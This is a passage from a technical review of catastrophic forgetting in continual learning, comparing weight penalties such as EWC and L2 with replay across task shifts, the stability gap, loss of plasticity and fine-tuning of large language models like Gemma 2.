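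Tasks can also change indefinitely while the lowest achievable cost stays at zero. In the regression problems of Levinstein and colleagues, described in the section on choosing λ, one set of weights fits every task exactly, however much the inputs differ. The capacity is therefore zero too.

The conclusion does hold for a steady target shift. If the sine waves' amplitude keeps growing and the network cannot distinguish the tasks, the error of the best single fit grows with the square of the number of tasks. No penalty can remove this error, because joint training has it too.

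### Scrambled and rotated digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues varied the shift size in the original paper on elastic weight consolidation, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a network on pairs of digit tasks that differed by a scrambled square in the middle of the image. The square was either 8 × 8 pixels, about 8% of the image, or 26 × 26 pixels, about 86%. They compared the two tasks' Fisher information in each layer to see whether both tasks depended on the same weights.

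With the small square, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. With the large one, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights close to the output, where the ten digit labels had not changed. After a large input shift, EWC therefore interferes less with learning the new task in the early layers. But if the new task hardly uses the old task's weights, training on it may also cause less forgetting, so there is less for the penalty to prevent. The test measured only the overlap, so it does not show which effect is larger.

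Rotating images by different angles varies the shift on a finer scale. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on upright digits and then on digits turned by a fixed angle, using EWC, plain training and several other methods. They plotted accuracy on the upright digits against the angle and found that larger angles were harder. This directly compares a penalty with no penalty across shift sizes, but the graph covers only the old task, so a network that never learned the turned digits would show no forgetting. The discussion also focuses on two other methods and does not describe how EWC's lead over plain training changes with the angle.

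Farajtabar and colleagues trained on a sequence of five scrambled-digit tasks. Final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 79.6% with plain training, 80.6% with EWC and 91.1% with joint training, so EWC gained about 1 point of a possible 11.5. Hsu and colleagues found a much larger gain, about 17 points, on ten tasks of the same kind. Both studies scrambled the pixels completely, so the shift between tasks was nominally the same size, and the difference must come from the number of tasks, the optimizer, the tuning or other training details. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of shift size, so comparing one paper's gain on rotated digits with another's gain on scrambled digits is weak evidence about that effect.

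*CPR* (2020) compares the two kinds of shift in one study, with ten tasks of each. The table shows three penalty methods without the training term that the paper proposes. AGS-CL penalizes groups of weights together instead of single weights. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Scrambled: accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence | Rotated: accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
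| EWC | 75.6 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 74.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 98.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AGS-CL | 76.8 | 0.3 | 20.4 | 97.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Final accuracy was far higher on the rotated digits. The penalties may have worked better there, or the rotated tasks may have been easier, and we can't tell which without results from an unpenalized network. The table shows that the best compromise between preventing forgetting and learning new tasks depends on the shift. AGS-CL forgot the least and learned new tasks the worst in both cases. It came first on the scrambled digits, where there was a lot of forgetting to prevent, and last on the rotated ones, where there was very little.

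#### Replay at 10° and 90°

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) tests replay without a penalty at two rotation angles. The network first learned one digit task, then trained on rotated digits while replaying a small buffer of old examples. The table shows the test accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

| Examples of the second task | Rotation of 10° | Rotation of 90° |
|---|---|---|
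| 1,000 | 86.2 | 69.4 |
| 20,000 | 91.6 | 33.4 |

With a 10° shift, further training on the second task also improved performance on the first. With a 90° shift, it cut accuracy on the first task by more than half, even though the network had memorized the examples in the buffer and still classified them all correctly.

Stopping after 1,000 examples acts as a mild weight penalty. Compared with the longer run, it lowered old-task accuracy by 5 points at 10° and raised it by 36 points at 90°. This is indirect evidence that limiting weight changes protects the old task more after a larger shift, even with replay. The table omits accuracy on the second task, so poorer learning of that task (intransigence) may offset some or all of the gain.

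Few studies vary both the shift and λ. Hiratani's test on permuted digits, described in the section on two tasks, did so.

### How different the tasks look to the network

How different two tasks are depends on what the network has learned as well as on the images, so a rotation angle or a share of scrambled pixels captures only part of the difference. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) encountered this problem in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, when two experiments with similar photographs gave opposite results.

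In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, then learned a second pair. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In another experiment, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, then a new pair of one kind. It forgot more about the classes that resembled the new pair.

Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the contradiction to what the network learned from the first task. Training only on animals doesn't push a network to represent animals and objects differently, so even an object task activates many of the same features. A network that has learned to tell them apart uses more separate features, so training on animals then does less harm to objects. To test this, they added a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encourages the network to represent unfamiliar images differently.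 The network then forgot less, although the two original tasks were unchanged.

Next they gradually varied the similarity between the tasks. Each image in the second task was a weighted average of an old image and a new one, with the labels averaged in the same way. Forgetting was worst at intermediate mixtures, as in the linear theory.

They also tested EWC and replay, but varied the strength of each method instead of the similarity of the tasks. The main experiment used a fixed pair of tasks, five classes of CIFAR-10 followed by the other five. A stronger EWC penalty or a larger share of replayed data kept the activity of the deeper layers closer to what it had been before the second task. Both methods therefore stabilize the same layers, but these experiments did not test whether either helps more at the mixtures where forgetting is worst.

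Another of their experiments suggests that an L2 penalty could slow learning unnecessarily after a very large shift. They froze all layers except the last and rotated the second task's features until they hardly overlapped with the first task's. Training on the second task then changed the last layer's weights a lot but barely affected the predictions on the first task. An L2 penalty would have resisted these weight changes even though they caused almost no forgetting.

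#### A penalty against replay at different similarities

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) tested both EWC and replay across a range of task similarities in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*. A small "student" network learned to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, with a separate output layer for each. The similarity between the teachers ranged from 0 (unrelated weights) to 1 (identical weights).

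In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to learn both teachers perfectly. The student uses one unit for the first teacher and leaves the other almost idle. What happens next depends on the similarity:

- If the second teacher is nearly identical, the student reuses the first unit, which barely needs to change.
- If it is unrelated, the student mostly recruits the idle unit and leaves the first one alone.
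- If it is somewhat similar, the student adapts the first unit part of the way and makes up the difference with the second. This damages what it learned from the first teacher.

Replay did much better than a penalty when the teachers were nearly identical or unrelated. At intermediate similarity it could do worse, an effect that Lee and colleagues call "catastrophic slowing". The better method can therefore change twice as tasks go from very similar to very different. The setup favors penalties, since the student has a spare unit and knows which teacher it is imitating.

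Learning can also be restrained without a penalty. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia et al. (2025) compared "lazy" networks, whose features hardly change during training, with "rich" ones, whose features change a lot. They found that making a network wider reduces forgetting only if it also makes the network lazier. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring the Limits of Feature Learning in Continual Learning*, reports that the best amount of feature change depends on how similar the tasks are. If the best λ also depends on task similarity, no single value is best for every shift size.

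#### A null result in reinforcement learning

The link between similarity and forgetting does not appear in every experiment. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a maze-like network of connected points in as few steps as possible, then trained it on a distorted version of the maze and tested it on the original. Graham used three maze sizes and ten degrees of distortion, and ran 100 trials.

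Forgetting varied widely, with some agents' step counts changing by thousands. Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone, and suggests that similarity and maze complexity may interact. In the two smaller mazes, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, which is the opposite of what the linear theory predicts.

The experiment was not well suited to detecting an effect. Very similar and very different mazes were rare, so the averages for them came from few cases. The measure of forgetting was the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved by 500 steps counted the same as one that got worse by 500. The agent also chose its moves partly at random during the test, which added noise.

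The experiment is also only loosely related to those on neural networks. The agent stored its knowledge in a table with a separate value for each move from each point, so learning about one point did not directly overwrite the values for another, whereas in a network with shared weights it can. The experiment used neither a weight penalty nor replay, so its result is not direct evidence on whether a penalty helps more after a larger shift.

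### Forgetting with no shift at all

A scale of shift sizes should start at zero, where networks still forget. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, randomly divided image data sets into chunks with the same mix of classes, so the data distribution did not change between chunks. The network trained on one chunk at a time and never returned to earlier ones.

They compared three ways of training on the same images, using ten tasks or chunks. They trained with DER++, which replays stored examples together with the network's earlier outputs for them. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced set of photographs in 200 classes. Accuracies are percentages.

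| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 73.7 | 60.6 |
| Ten random chunks | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Ten tasks with different classes | 53.0 | 39.0 |

About half of the total loss in accuracy (50% and 47%) occurred without any shift. The network fitted each chunk perfectly, but its accuracy on that chunk soon fell to the same level as on images it had never seen. A study that compares a large shift only with joint training therefore overstates how much of the loss the shift causes.

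Lee and Storkey also tested six continual learning methods on the chunks, including EWC. Only some replay methods beat plain training, and only on very small chunks, where the stored examples added substantially to the data. EWC usually beats plain training when the tasks differ, so this result is consistent with its penalty helping more after a larger shift.

This evidence is weaker because Lee and Storkey took the methods' settings from earlier work on tasks with different classes and used the same learning rate for every method on the chunks. The two-task theory predicts that noisy data need a stronger penalty when the shift is small, so a λ chosen for a large shift could be too weak for chunks.

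Their remedy also suggests that restraining the weights can help without a shift. They saved the weights after each chunk and predicted with the average of all saved weights. On the smallest chunks they tried, this raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. It also raised accuracy in most of their tests on tasks with different classes.

Lee and Storkey point out that, for linear regression, Bayesian updating gives the same answer however the data are divided into chunks. This updating amounts to Huszár's rule, which uses a single penalty that gets stronger with each chunk. A well-chosen penalty can therefore remove all the performance loss from chunking in this case.

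An example shows how much the penalty's strength matters. Suppose ten chunks each give an independent estimate of one weight, with an error variance of 1. The network learns the first chunk without a penalty, and on each later chunk the penalty anchors the weight to the previous estimate.

| Training on chunks 2 to 10 | Error variance after ten chunks |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 |
| L2 penalty, λ equal to one chunk's curvature | 0.33 |
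| L2 penalty, λ nine times as large | 0.19 |
| L2 penalty, λ growing with the number of earlier chunks | 0.10 |

The penalty removes between 67% and 90% of the error even though the true weight never changes. A study that found no gain at zero shift would need to try several penalty strengths before concluding that a penalty cannot help there.

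## What a weight penalty cannot protect

A network can lose its old skills even when a weight penalty holds every old weight exactly in place. Changing the penalty strength λ often cannot fix this, because the penalty acts on the wrong quantity or acts too late. Replay avoids some of these failures but not all.

### Telling old classes from new ones

In class-incremental learning, the network must choose between classes that it never saw together in training. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, argue that a weight penalty cannot teach it to do so. Suppose task A is to tell white cats from black cats, and task B is to tell white dogs from black dogs. A network can learn both tasks from fur color alone, and a penalty can preserve everything it learned, but the network may still have no feature that separates a white cat from a white dog.

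They also give a numerical example with a linear classifier, which has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector has the highest dot product with the input. Task A has the input (−1, 1) in class 0 and the input (1, 1) in class 1, and the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0) classify both correctly. Task B has the input (0, −2) in class 2 and the input (−3, −2) in class 3, and two new vectors, (1, 2) and (−1, 3), separate these from each other. The old vectors have not changed, but the input (−1, 1) now scores 1 for its own class and 4 for class 3.

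The example trains classes 2 and 3 only against each other, so an obvious objection is that a real classifier would compare all four scores while it learns task B. That helps with the new inputs but does not settle the old ones. Here are two other pairs of new vectors, again with the old vectors unchanged:

| New vectors (class 2, class 3) | New inputs, all four classes competing | Old input (−1, 1) |
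|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −2), (−1, −1) | Both correct | Correct: scores 1 for class 0 and 0 for class 3 |
| (1, −1), (−2, −0.5) | Both correct | Wrong: scores 1 for class 0 and 1.5 for class 3 |

Task B's data does not show which pair also works for the old input. A penalty pulling the new vectors towards zero would not favor either pair, because both have the same total squared length.

Lesort and colleagues tested the argument on three sets of small images (digits, clothing and Japanese characters) with ten classes each. When the network was given the set each test image came from, EWC and two related methods did much better than plain training. When it had to classify images among all 30 classes, they did almost no better than plain training, while replay of 100 images per class worked well in both cases. The researchers had tuned the penalty strengths for the easier setting, which may exaggerate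 the contrast.

van de Ven and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs, with separate tuning less of a concern because the gap is so large. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and froze the network's early layers after pretraining them on similar images. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
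| New task alone | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| A small separate network per task | 76.8 | – | – |
| A generative model per class | – | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The penalties' good results in the first column are also less impressive than they look, because giving each task its own small network scored slightly higher than either penalty. The separate networks had the same total number of weights and rule out forgetting by design.

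By this argument, a penalty cannot guarantee the right answer, but it may still succeed by luck or because the tasks are easy to tell apart. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, EWC did well on class-incremental permuted digits when the network had all its outputs from the start. Smith and colleagues' L2 penalty nearly matched joint training on ImageNet-R, but their network had been extensively pretrained, so its features probably separated many of the classes before the first task began.

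There are two main ways to address this failure. Replay puts old and new classes in the same batch, so the network learns to compare them. The other, which van de Ven and colleagues call template-based classification, postpones the comparison until test time. The generative classifier in the table trains a separate model of what each class looks like, then assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. It stored no old images and came within three points of joint training, though it used more weights than the other networks.

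#### Would perfect memory be enough?

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, asked how much of the gap to joint training would remain if a network forgot nothing. They saved a copy of the network after each task and trained one linear classifier on the combined features of all the copies. For comparison, at each stage they trained a single network on all the data so far and tested its features the same way.

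In a small demonstration, task A was to sort clean digits into odd and even, and task B was to sort noisy digits into small and large. The test was to sort noisy digits into odd and even, which requires a skill from each task. The saved copies did better than a network trained on the tasks in the ordinary sequential way, but a network trained on both tasks together did better still. The same gap appeared when the researchers divided photographs into four random chunks, as Lee and Storkey had done.

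So a method that only preserves what the network has already learned can fall short of joint training even if it works perfectly. One weakness of the test is that the saved copies cannot improve their old features during later tasks, as a single network could. Hess and colleagues checked this and judged the effect to be minor. Their result does not apply to a penalty that exactly reproduces task A's loss at every setting of the weights, because training with such a penalty is joint training, but no practical penalty comes close to that.

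### Preserving behavior instead of weights

A large weight change can leave a network's outputs the same, as Pan and colleagues' example of swapped hidden units showed, and a tiny change can alter every output. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x, with a = 10 and b = 0.1 after task A, so its prediction equals x. The table compares two weight changes during training on task B. The penalties omit the factor λ/2, and the last column gives the true squared change in the prediction at x = 1.

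| New weights | Prediction at x = 1 | L2 penalty | Diagonal Fisher penalty | Full Fisher penalty | Squared change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0.2 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 5, b = 0.2 | 1 | 25.01 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The small change in the first row doubles every prediction, while the large change in the second row leaves them all unchanged but has an L2 penalty 2,500 times higher. Importance weighting corrects the penalty in the first row, since the Fisher information is 100 for b and 0.01 for a. It still penalizes the harmless change more than the harmful one, because the diagonal Fisher matrix treats the two weights as independent. The full Fisher matrix ranks the two changes correctly but doesn't give the correct penalty values, because it describes the model only near the old weights.

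van de Ven and colleagues see this as an inherent difficulty with weight penalties and suggest that penalizing changes in the outputs may be more effective. The objective becomes

L_B(θ) + λ · (average over chosen inputs x of D(f_θ(x), f_A(x))),

where f_A is the network as it was after task A and D measures how far the new output is from the old one. In the example, the penalty would be zero for the second row whatever the weights do.

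The difficulty is then choosing the inputs on which to compare outputs. Using every old input would work, but it requires storing all the old data. Robins showed in 1995 that random patterns can be good enough for simple problems. Learning without Forgetting uses the new task's inputs, so it stores no data. It tends to work when the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure, as photographs of different objects do, but the new inputs may not draw on the skills that the old task needed. FROMP keeps a few well-chosen old inputs.

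In tests by van de Ven and colleagues, penalizing changes in outputs worked better than penalizing changes in weights, which fits this account. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes outputs, reached 25.6%, three times the score of either weight penalty. On class-incremental split MNIST it reached only 21.9%, barely above plain training, while FROMP, which also penalizes outputs, reached 77.4% with 100 stored images per class.

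An output penalty does not clearly beat replay. Applied to stored inputs, it amounts to replaying the old network's predictions, so it loses the main advantage of a weight penalty, which needs no old data. With the same number of stored images, ordinary replay beat FROMP, an output penalty, in two of the three settings on split MNIST and used less computation. FROMP needed too much computation to run on CIFAR-100. Hess and colleagues add that distillation, the usual form of output penalty, prevents forgetting but does not restore the benefit of seeing old and new data together, whereas replay restores some of it.

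### Far from the anchor

The logistic example in the section on replay showed that EWC's quadratic approximation of task A's loss gets worse as the weights move further from the anchor. In linear regression the quadratic is exact, but a penalty with the same strength in every direction still fails when the tasks are extremely dissimilar.

In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tried replacing EWC's single bell curve with a more accurate approximation of the posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate method, to draw samples from the true posterior. They then fitted a mixture of several bell curves to the samples and used this mixture as the prior for the next task.

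The test was deliberately easy. A tiny network, with ten units per hidden layer, had to separate circles from squares on a plane in five tasks, and the boundary extended further to the right with each task. The same network reached 100% accuracy when it learned all five together, so one posterior could serve every task. The sequential version still forgot earlier tasks and did no better than a method that uses a single Gaussian. It did clearly worse than that method when each task had its own output layer.

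Kessler and colleagues trace the error to the mixture. Its samples solved the current task as well as the original samples did, but it gave almost no probability to some regions of weight space that the next task needed. A summary can therefore be accurate for the old task and still be wrong about which weights the network can safely move to next. The experiment shows that even a computationally demanding approximation, for a network with very few weights, was not exact enough, but it does not show that exact Bayesian updating forgets.

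They also describe a case in which performance on the old task falls even though the updating is exact. A model with a single parameter estimates the mean of a stream of data, which is centered on −1 during the first task and on 1 during the second. After 110 observations of each, the estimate is close to 0, which suits neither task. After 20 observations of the first and 200 of the second, it is about 0.82, which fits the first task much worse than the second. This is a target shift, so joint training on the same observations would give the same two estimates. The remedy is a more flexible model or a signal that identifies the task.

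Their own alternative keeps a running Bayesian estimate of each class's average feature vector, instead of summarizing the posterior over a network's weights, and assigns an image to the class that fits best. On class-incremental split MNIST it scored 93.7%, compared with 33.0% for the single-bell-curve method. The comparison is uneven because the alternative also replays 200 stored images per task. With stored images, the single-bell-curve method averaged 53.0%, and its results varied widely from run to run.

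### The first steps of a new task

When training on task B begins, the weights are at the anchor θ_A, so the penalty's pull λ(θ − θ_A) is zero and the first step is the same for every λ. The pull grows as the weights move away from the anchor. With ηλ = 0.05 and a steady gradient from the new task, it cancels 40% of that gradient after ten steps and 64% after twenty.

The two-weight model from the first section shows how this can cause a drop in old-task performance followed by a recovery. Training on task A ends at the weights (1, 0), and the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. Task A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², which is also exactly the penalty that EWC would use with λ = 1. Joint training and an ideal weight penalty therefore follow the same path. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is:

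| Step | Weights | Prediction on A (target 1) | Prediction on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.90, −0.10) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8 | (0.71, −0.45) | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 50 | (0.94, −0.90) | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 100 | (0.99, −0.99) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Task B's gradient pushes both weights down equally at first, and the first weight returns to 1 only as the second takes on the whole change. Testing the model only at the end would show no forgetting.

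In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) discovered this pattern in real networks by testing after every training step instead of after every task, and named it the stability gap. The gap appeared with both EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, on split MNIST with a separate output layer per task and on digits rotated by 80° from one task to the next. It is easy to miss when testing is infrequent. In a replay experiment on split MNIST, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 73.0% with testing at every step, but 91.3% with testing every 100 steps.

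De Lange and colleagues also varied the size of the shift, using replay with 1,000 stored images and no weight penalty. The network learned three tasks, each with the digits rotated by a fixed angle from the previous task. The lowest accuracy on earlier tasks was 94.3% for rotations of 10°, 89.3% for 30°, 77.3% for 60° and 69.2% for 80°. Final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points from 10° to 80°, so most of the effect of a larger shift was temporary. A weight penalty would probably show a similar trend, since it has no effect at the first training step on a new task and a larger shift usually starts with a larger gradient, but they tested the penalties only at 80°.

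In their experiments, the gap was smaller but persisted even when the buffer held every past example. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* likewise reported that the gap remained under joint training. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) extended the finding to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents had to balance a pole in three versions of a simulation that differed only in how they encoded the pole's position and speed. With each of the four learning algorithms, performance on earlier versions dropped sharply after at least one switch, although the agents kept practicing those versions throughout.

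The drop is often avoidable in principle. For two of the four algorithms, Pusch and colleagues found that performance on the first version stayed high all along the straight line in weight space between the networks at the end of successive tasks. In the toy model, the equivalent path leaves the first weight at 1 and lowers only the second. Gradient descent does not take that path because each step goes in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest.

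This suggests changing how training updates the weights as well as the loss it minimizes. *Natural continual learning* (2021) combines a weight penalty with gradients rescaled by the inverse of an approximate Fisher matrix, which shortens steps in the directions that old tasks depend on, starting with the first step. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reduced the stability gap on several image benchmarks by adjusting how strongly the network's units respond, an idea inspired by the brain chemical noradrenaline.

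*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* combined replay with the gradient-blocking rule from gradient episodic memory in preregistered experiments and found no clear and consistent benefit. Methods that give each task its own part of the network have no gap, but they work only when the current task is known, and they limit how much one task can help another.

### The ability to keep learning

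A strong weight penalty eventually stops a network from learning. Suppose every task has the same curvature and the penalty adds up each weight's importance to all earlier tasks, as in Huszár's correction to EWC. On task k, each weight moves only 1/k of the way to the new task's best value, which is 10% on the tenth task and 2% on the fiftieth. This is ideal if the tasks' best weights scatter around a common solution, but if they keep moving in one direction, the network falls further and further behind.

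Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks when no weight penalty is used. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of two-class problems made from ImageNet photographs, all of similar difficulty. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early problems, but by the 2,000th it was no better, or only slightly better, than a linear model. The network was tested only on the problem it had just learned, so the decline came from a reduced ability to learn new problems rather than from forgetting old ones.

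An L2 penalty that pulls weights toward zero largely solved this problem, and the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues suggest that small weights keep a network adaptable. With the Adam optimizer, for example, each step has a roughly fixed maximum size, so a large weight takes more steps than a small one to change by the same proportion.

The same L2 penalty worked less well in two other experiments. In one, a network trained with the penalty learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, with all the old images kept in the training data. After all 100 classes, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk. The penalty slowed the decline in performance but made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good gait. Dohare and colleagues got their best results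 by also resetting a tiny share of little-used units to new random values during training.

Kumar and colleagues compared two anchors for the weight penalty, zero and the initial weights, on five sequences of image tasks. The zero anchor prevented the loss of plasticity on two sequences, scrambled digits and pairs of ImageNet classes. It did poorly on the other three, two of which gave the same images new random labels in every task. The initial-weights anchor ranked among the best three methods on all five. One likely reason the zero anchor did worse is that pulling every weight towards zero also makes a layer's units more alike, so the network has fewer distinct features to build on.

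The specific initial weights matter too. When Kumar and colleagues drew a fresh random anchor at every step, performance was much worse than when they anchored to the initial weights. The fresh anchors average out to zero, so this is roughly a penalty towards zero with added noise. They used small networks to make the problem appear sooner, but anchoring to the initial weights still worked in networks four times as wide.

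The study measured only how quickly the network learned each new task, not how much it forgot. Learning quickly and remembering conflict here, because returning unused weights to their starting values also erases what earlier tasks stored there. Pulling weights towards both their starting values and the values learned on earlier tasks is only a compromise. If a weight started at 0.3 and task A moved it to 1, equal penalties towards the two values leave it at 0.65 when task B does not use it, which undoes half of task A's change.

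## Weight penalties in large language models

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, specialized collection, such as medical questions or text in one language. In the terms used so far, pretraining is task A and fine-tuning is task B. Task A covers nearly everything the model can do, and the person who fine-tunes the model has often never seen the pretraining data.

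### The pretrained model as anchor

At the first fine-tuning, the pretrained weights are also the latest weights, so a penalty anchored at either is the same. At the second, a penalty anchored at the pretrained weights pulls the model away from what it learned in the first fine-tuning, while one anchored at the latest weights protects that learning.

Many users train only LoRA weights, which are two narrow matrices A and B whose product BA is added to a frozen weight matrix W₀. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Ordinary weight decay on A and B shrinks BA, so it pulls the model towards the pretrained weights. With LoRA, an anchor at zero therefore protects what the model learned in pretraining, but not an earlier task that the same adapter has learned.

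An L2 penalty needs only the pretrained weights, which the user already has. EWC also needs examples of the old task to estimate how much each weight matters, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, note that the original pretraining data are typically unavailable. The user has to choose substitute data, and EWC then protects the weights that matter for those data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, stress that weight penalties work only as well as these importance estimates.

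Weight penalties can also need more storage than replay when the stored data is text. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, an L2 penalty needs 14 GB for the anchor, and EWC needs 28 GB for the anchor and the importance values. A million tokens of stored text take about 4 MB. The survey *Beyond Static Models* by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gives the opposite ranking, with low storage for penalties and high storage for replay.

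### EWC on Gemma 2

The best evidence for a penalty comes from Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They continued pretraining the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, on Lithuanian web text, with all weights trainable. They estimated Fisher information from MMLU questions in place of the unavailable pretraining data, and trained one model for each of six penalty strengths between 0 and 10¹².

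These strengths look large because the Fisher values are so small. For example, if the squared length of the loss gradient is 1, the average Fisher value over 2 billion weights is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a λ of 10⁹, the penalty strength for an average weight is then only 0.5.

Each model was tested on seven benchmarks in both English and Lithuanian. Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply, often below that of the original model. The model got much worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems, probably because the web text contained little math. With EWC, the model kept its English scores on all seven benchmarks and improved its Lithuanian scores on five. At a penalty strength of 10¹², the model hardly changed.

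The useful range of λ seems narrow. The model kept its math skill only when λ was above about 10⁶, and from about 10⁹ upwards its Lithuanian answers became less fluent, as measured by a separate Lithuanian language model. Šliogeris and colleagues did not test any values in between, and they call the choice of λ an open question.

They also compared EWC only with no penalty. A lower learning rate, an L2 penalty or a little replay might have worked just as well. MMLU is both the source of the Fisher values and one of the seven benchmarks, so the other six are better evidence.

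### Facts that a penalty did not save

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a more controlled test. They invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. They trained two small language models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, first on biographies of 100,000 people and then on biographies of the other 20,000. The new facts do not contradict the old ones, so a single set of weights could in principle store both.

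The table shows the share of facts for which the model gets the first token right and, for new facts, the share it completes exactly. Before the second stage, both models scored about 95% on the old facts. Each run stopped once the model had learned the first tokens of the new facts.

| | Pythia: old facts | New facts | New, exact | Qwen: old facts | New facts | New, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
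| No penalty | 9.1 | 94.3 | 68.5 | 25.2 | 95.4 | 65.2 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁶ | 9.0 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 23.2 | 95.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁷ | 9.1 | 92.7 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 93.4 | 18.6 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁸ | 8.7 | 93.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 95.2 | 10.0 |
| Replay, 10% of the data | – | – | – | 94.2 | 95.5 | 84.2 |

EWC preserved none of the old facts and made the model worse at completing the new ones. Replaying one biography for each person in the old data preserved almost all of the old facts.

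Wang, Shang and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified one-layer language model. Its weights record how strongly each token, such as a first name, supports each possible answer. The model retains its old knowledge about a token only if all of that token's weights have substantial importance. EWC assigns many of them very little importance, so they drift to values that fit the new data. They conclude that a penalty changes how fast a model forgets but not the state it eventually reaches.

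This conclusion is too strong. The paper's equation for the trained weights contains a pull towards the old values that grows with the penalty strength λ, and the paper describes this strength as a trade-off between old and new knowledge. The final weight also depends on λ in the one-weight model from the section on two tasks. The argument holds only for weights whose importance is close to zero.

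An L2 penalty has no such weights, because it holds all weights equally. It would therefore change where training ends, though it might also keep the model from learning the new facts. The experiment did not include an L2 penalty.

The Gemma result does not necessarily conflict with this. The English benchmarks mostly test broad skills, such as reading and reasoning, while the biographies test half a million separate facts, which a single importance value per weight can hardly protect. The Gemma runs also used a learning rate of 0.0002, four times the highest rate in the second stage of the biography test. Some of the damage that EWC prevented in Gemma may have come from large steps, and almost any restraint would have reduced it.

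### When importance values go out of date

EWC measures importance at the old weights, but a weight's importance can change when the others move. The model from the previous section predicts a·b·x. When a = 10 and b = 0.1, the Fisher information is 100 for b and 0.01 for a. If training moves both weights to 1, the predictions stay the same, but both weights now matter equally. EWC's penalty coefficient for b would still be 10,000 times the one for a.

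Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on a sequence of text classification tasks and compared the gradients of randomly chosen examples early in training with their gradients at later steps. The two pointed in increasingly different directions, so a penalty based on the early gradients no longer protected performance on earlier tasks as intended.

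The DOC method keeps the protected directions up to date without old data. It assumes that the tasks share most of the directions in which fine-tuning moves the model, so the new task's updates also show how the old directions have shifted. DOC tracks the main directions with a running principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then removes the part of each new gradient that points along the tracked directions.

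With LLaMA-7B, average accuracy was 77.7% on a standard benchmark and 73.4% on longer task sequences, compared with 76.5% and 71.9% for O-LoRA, which protects fixed directions. The gains are small, so either the method tracks directions imperfectly or stale directions cause only part of the forgetting.

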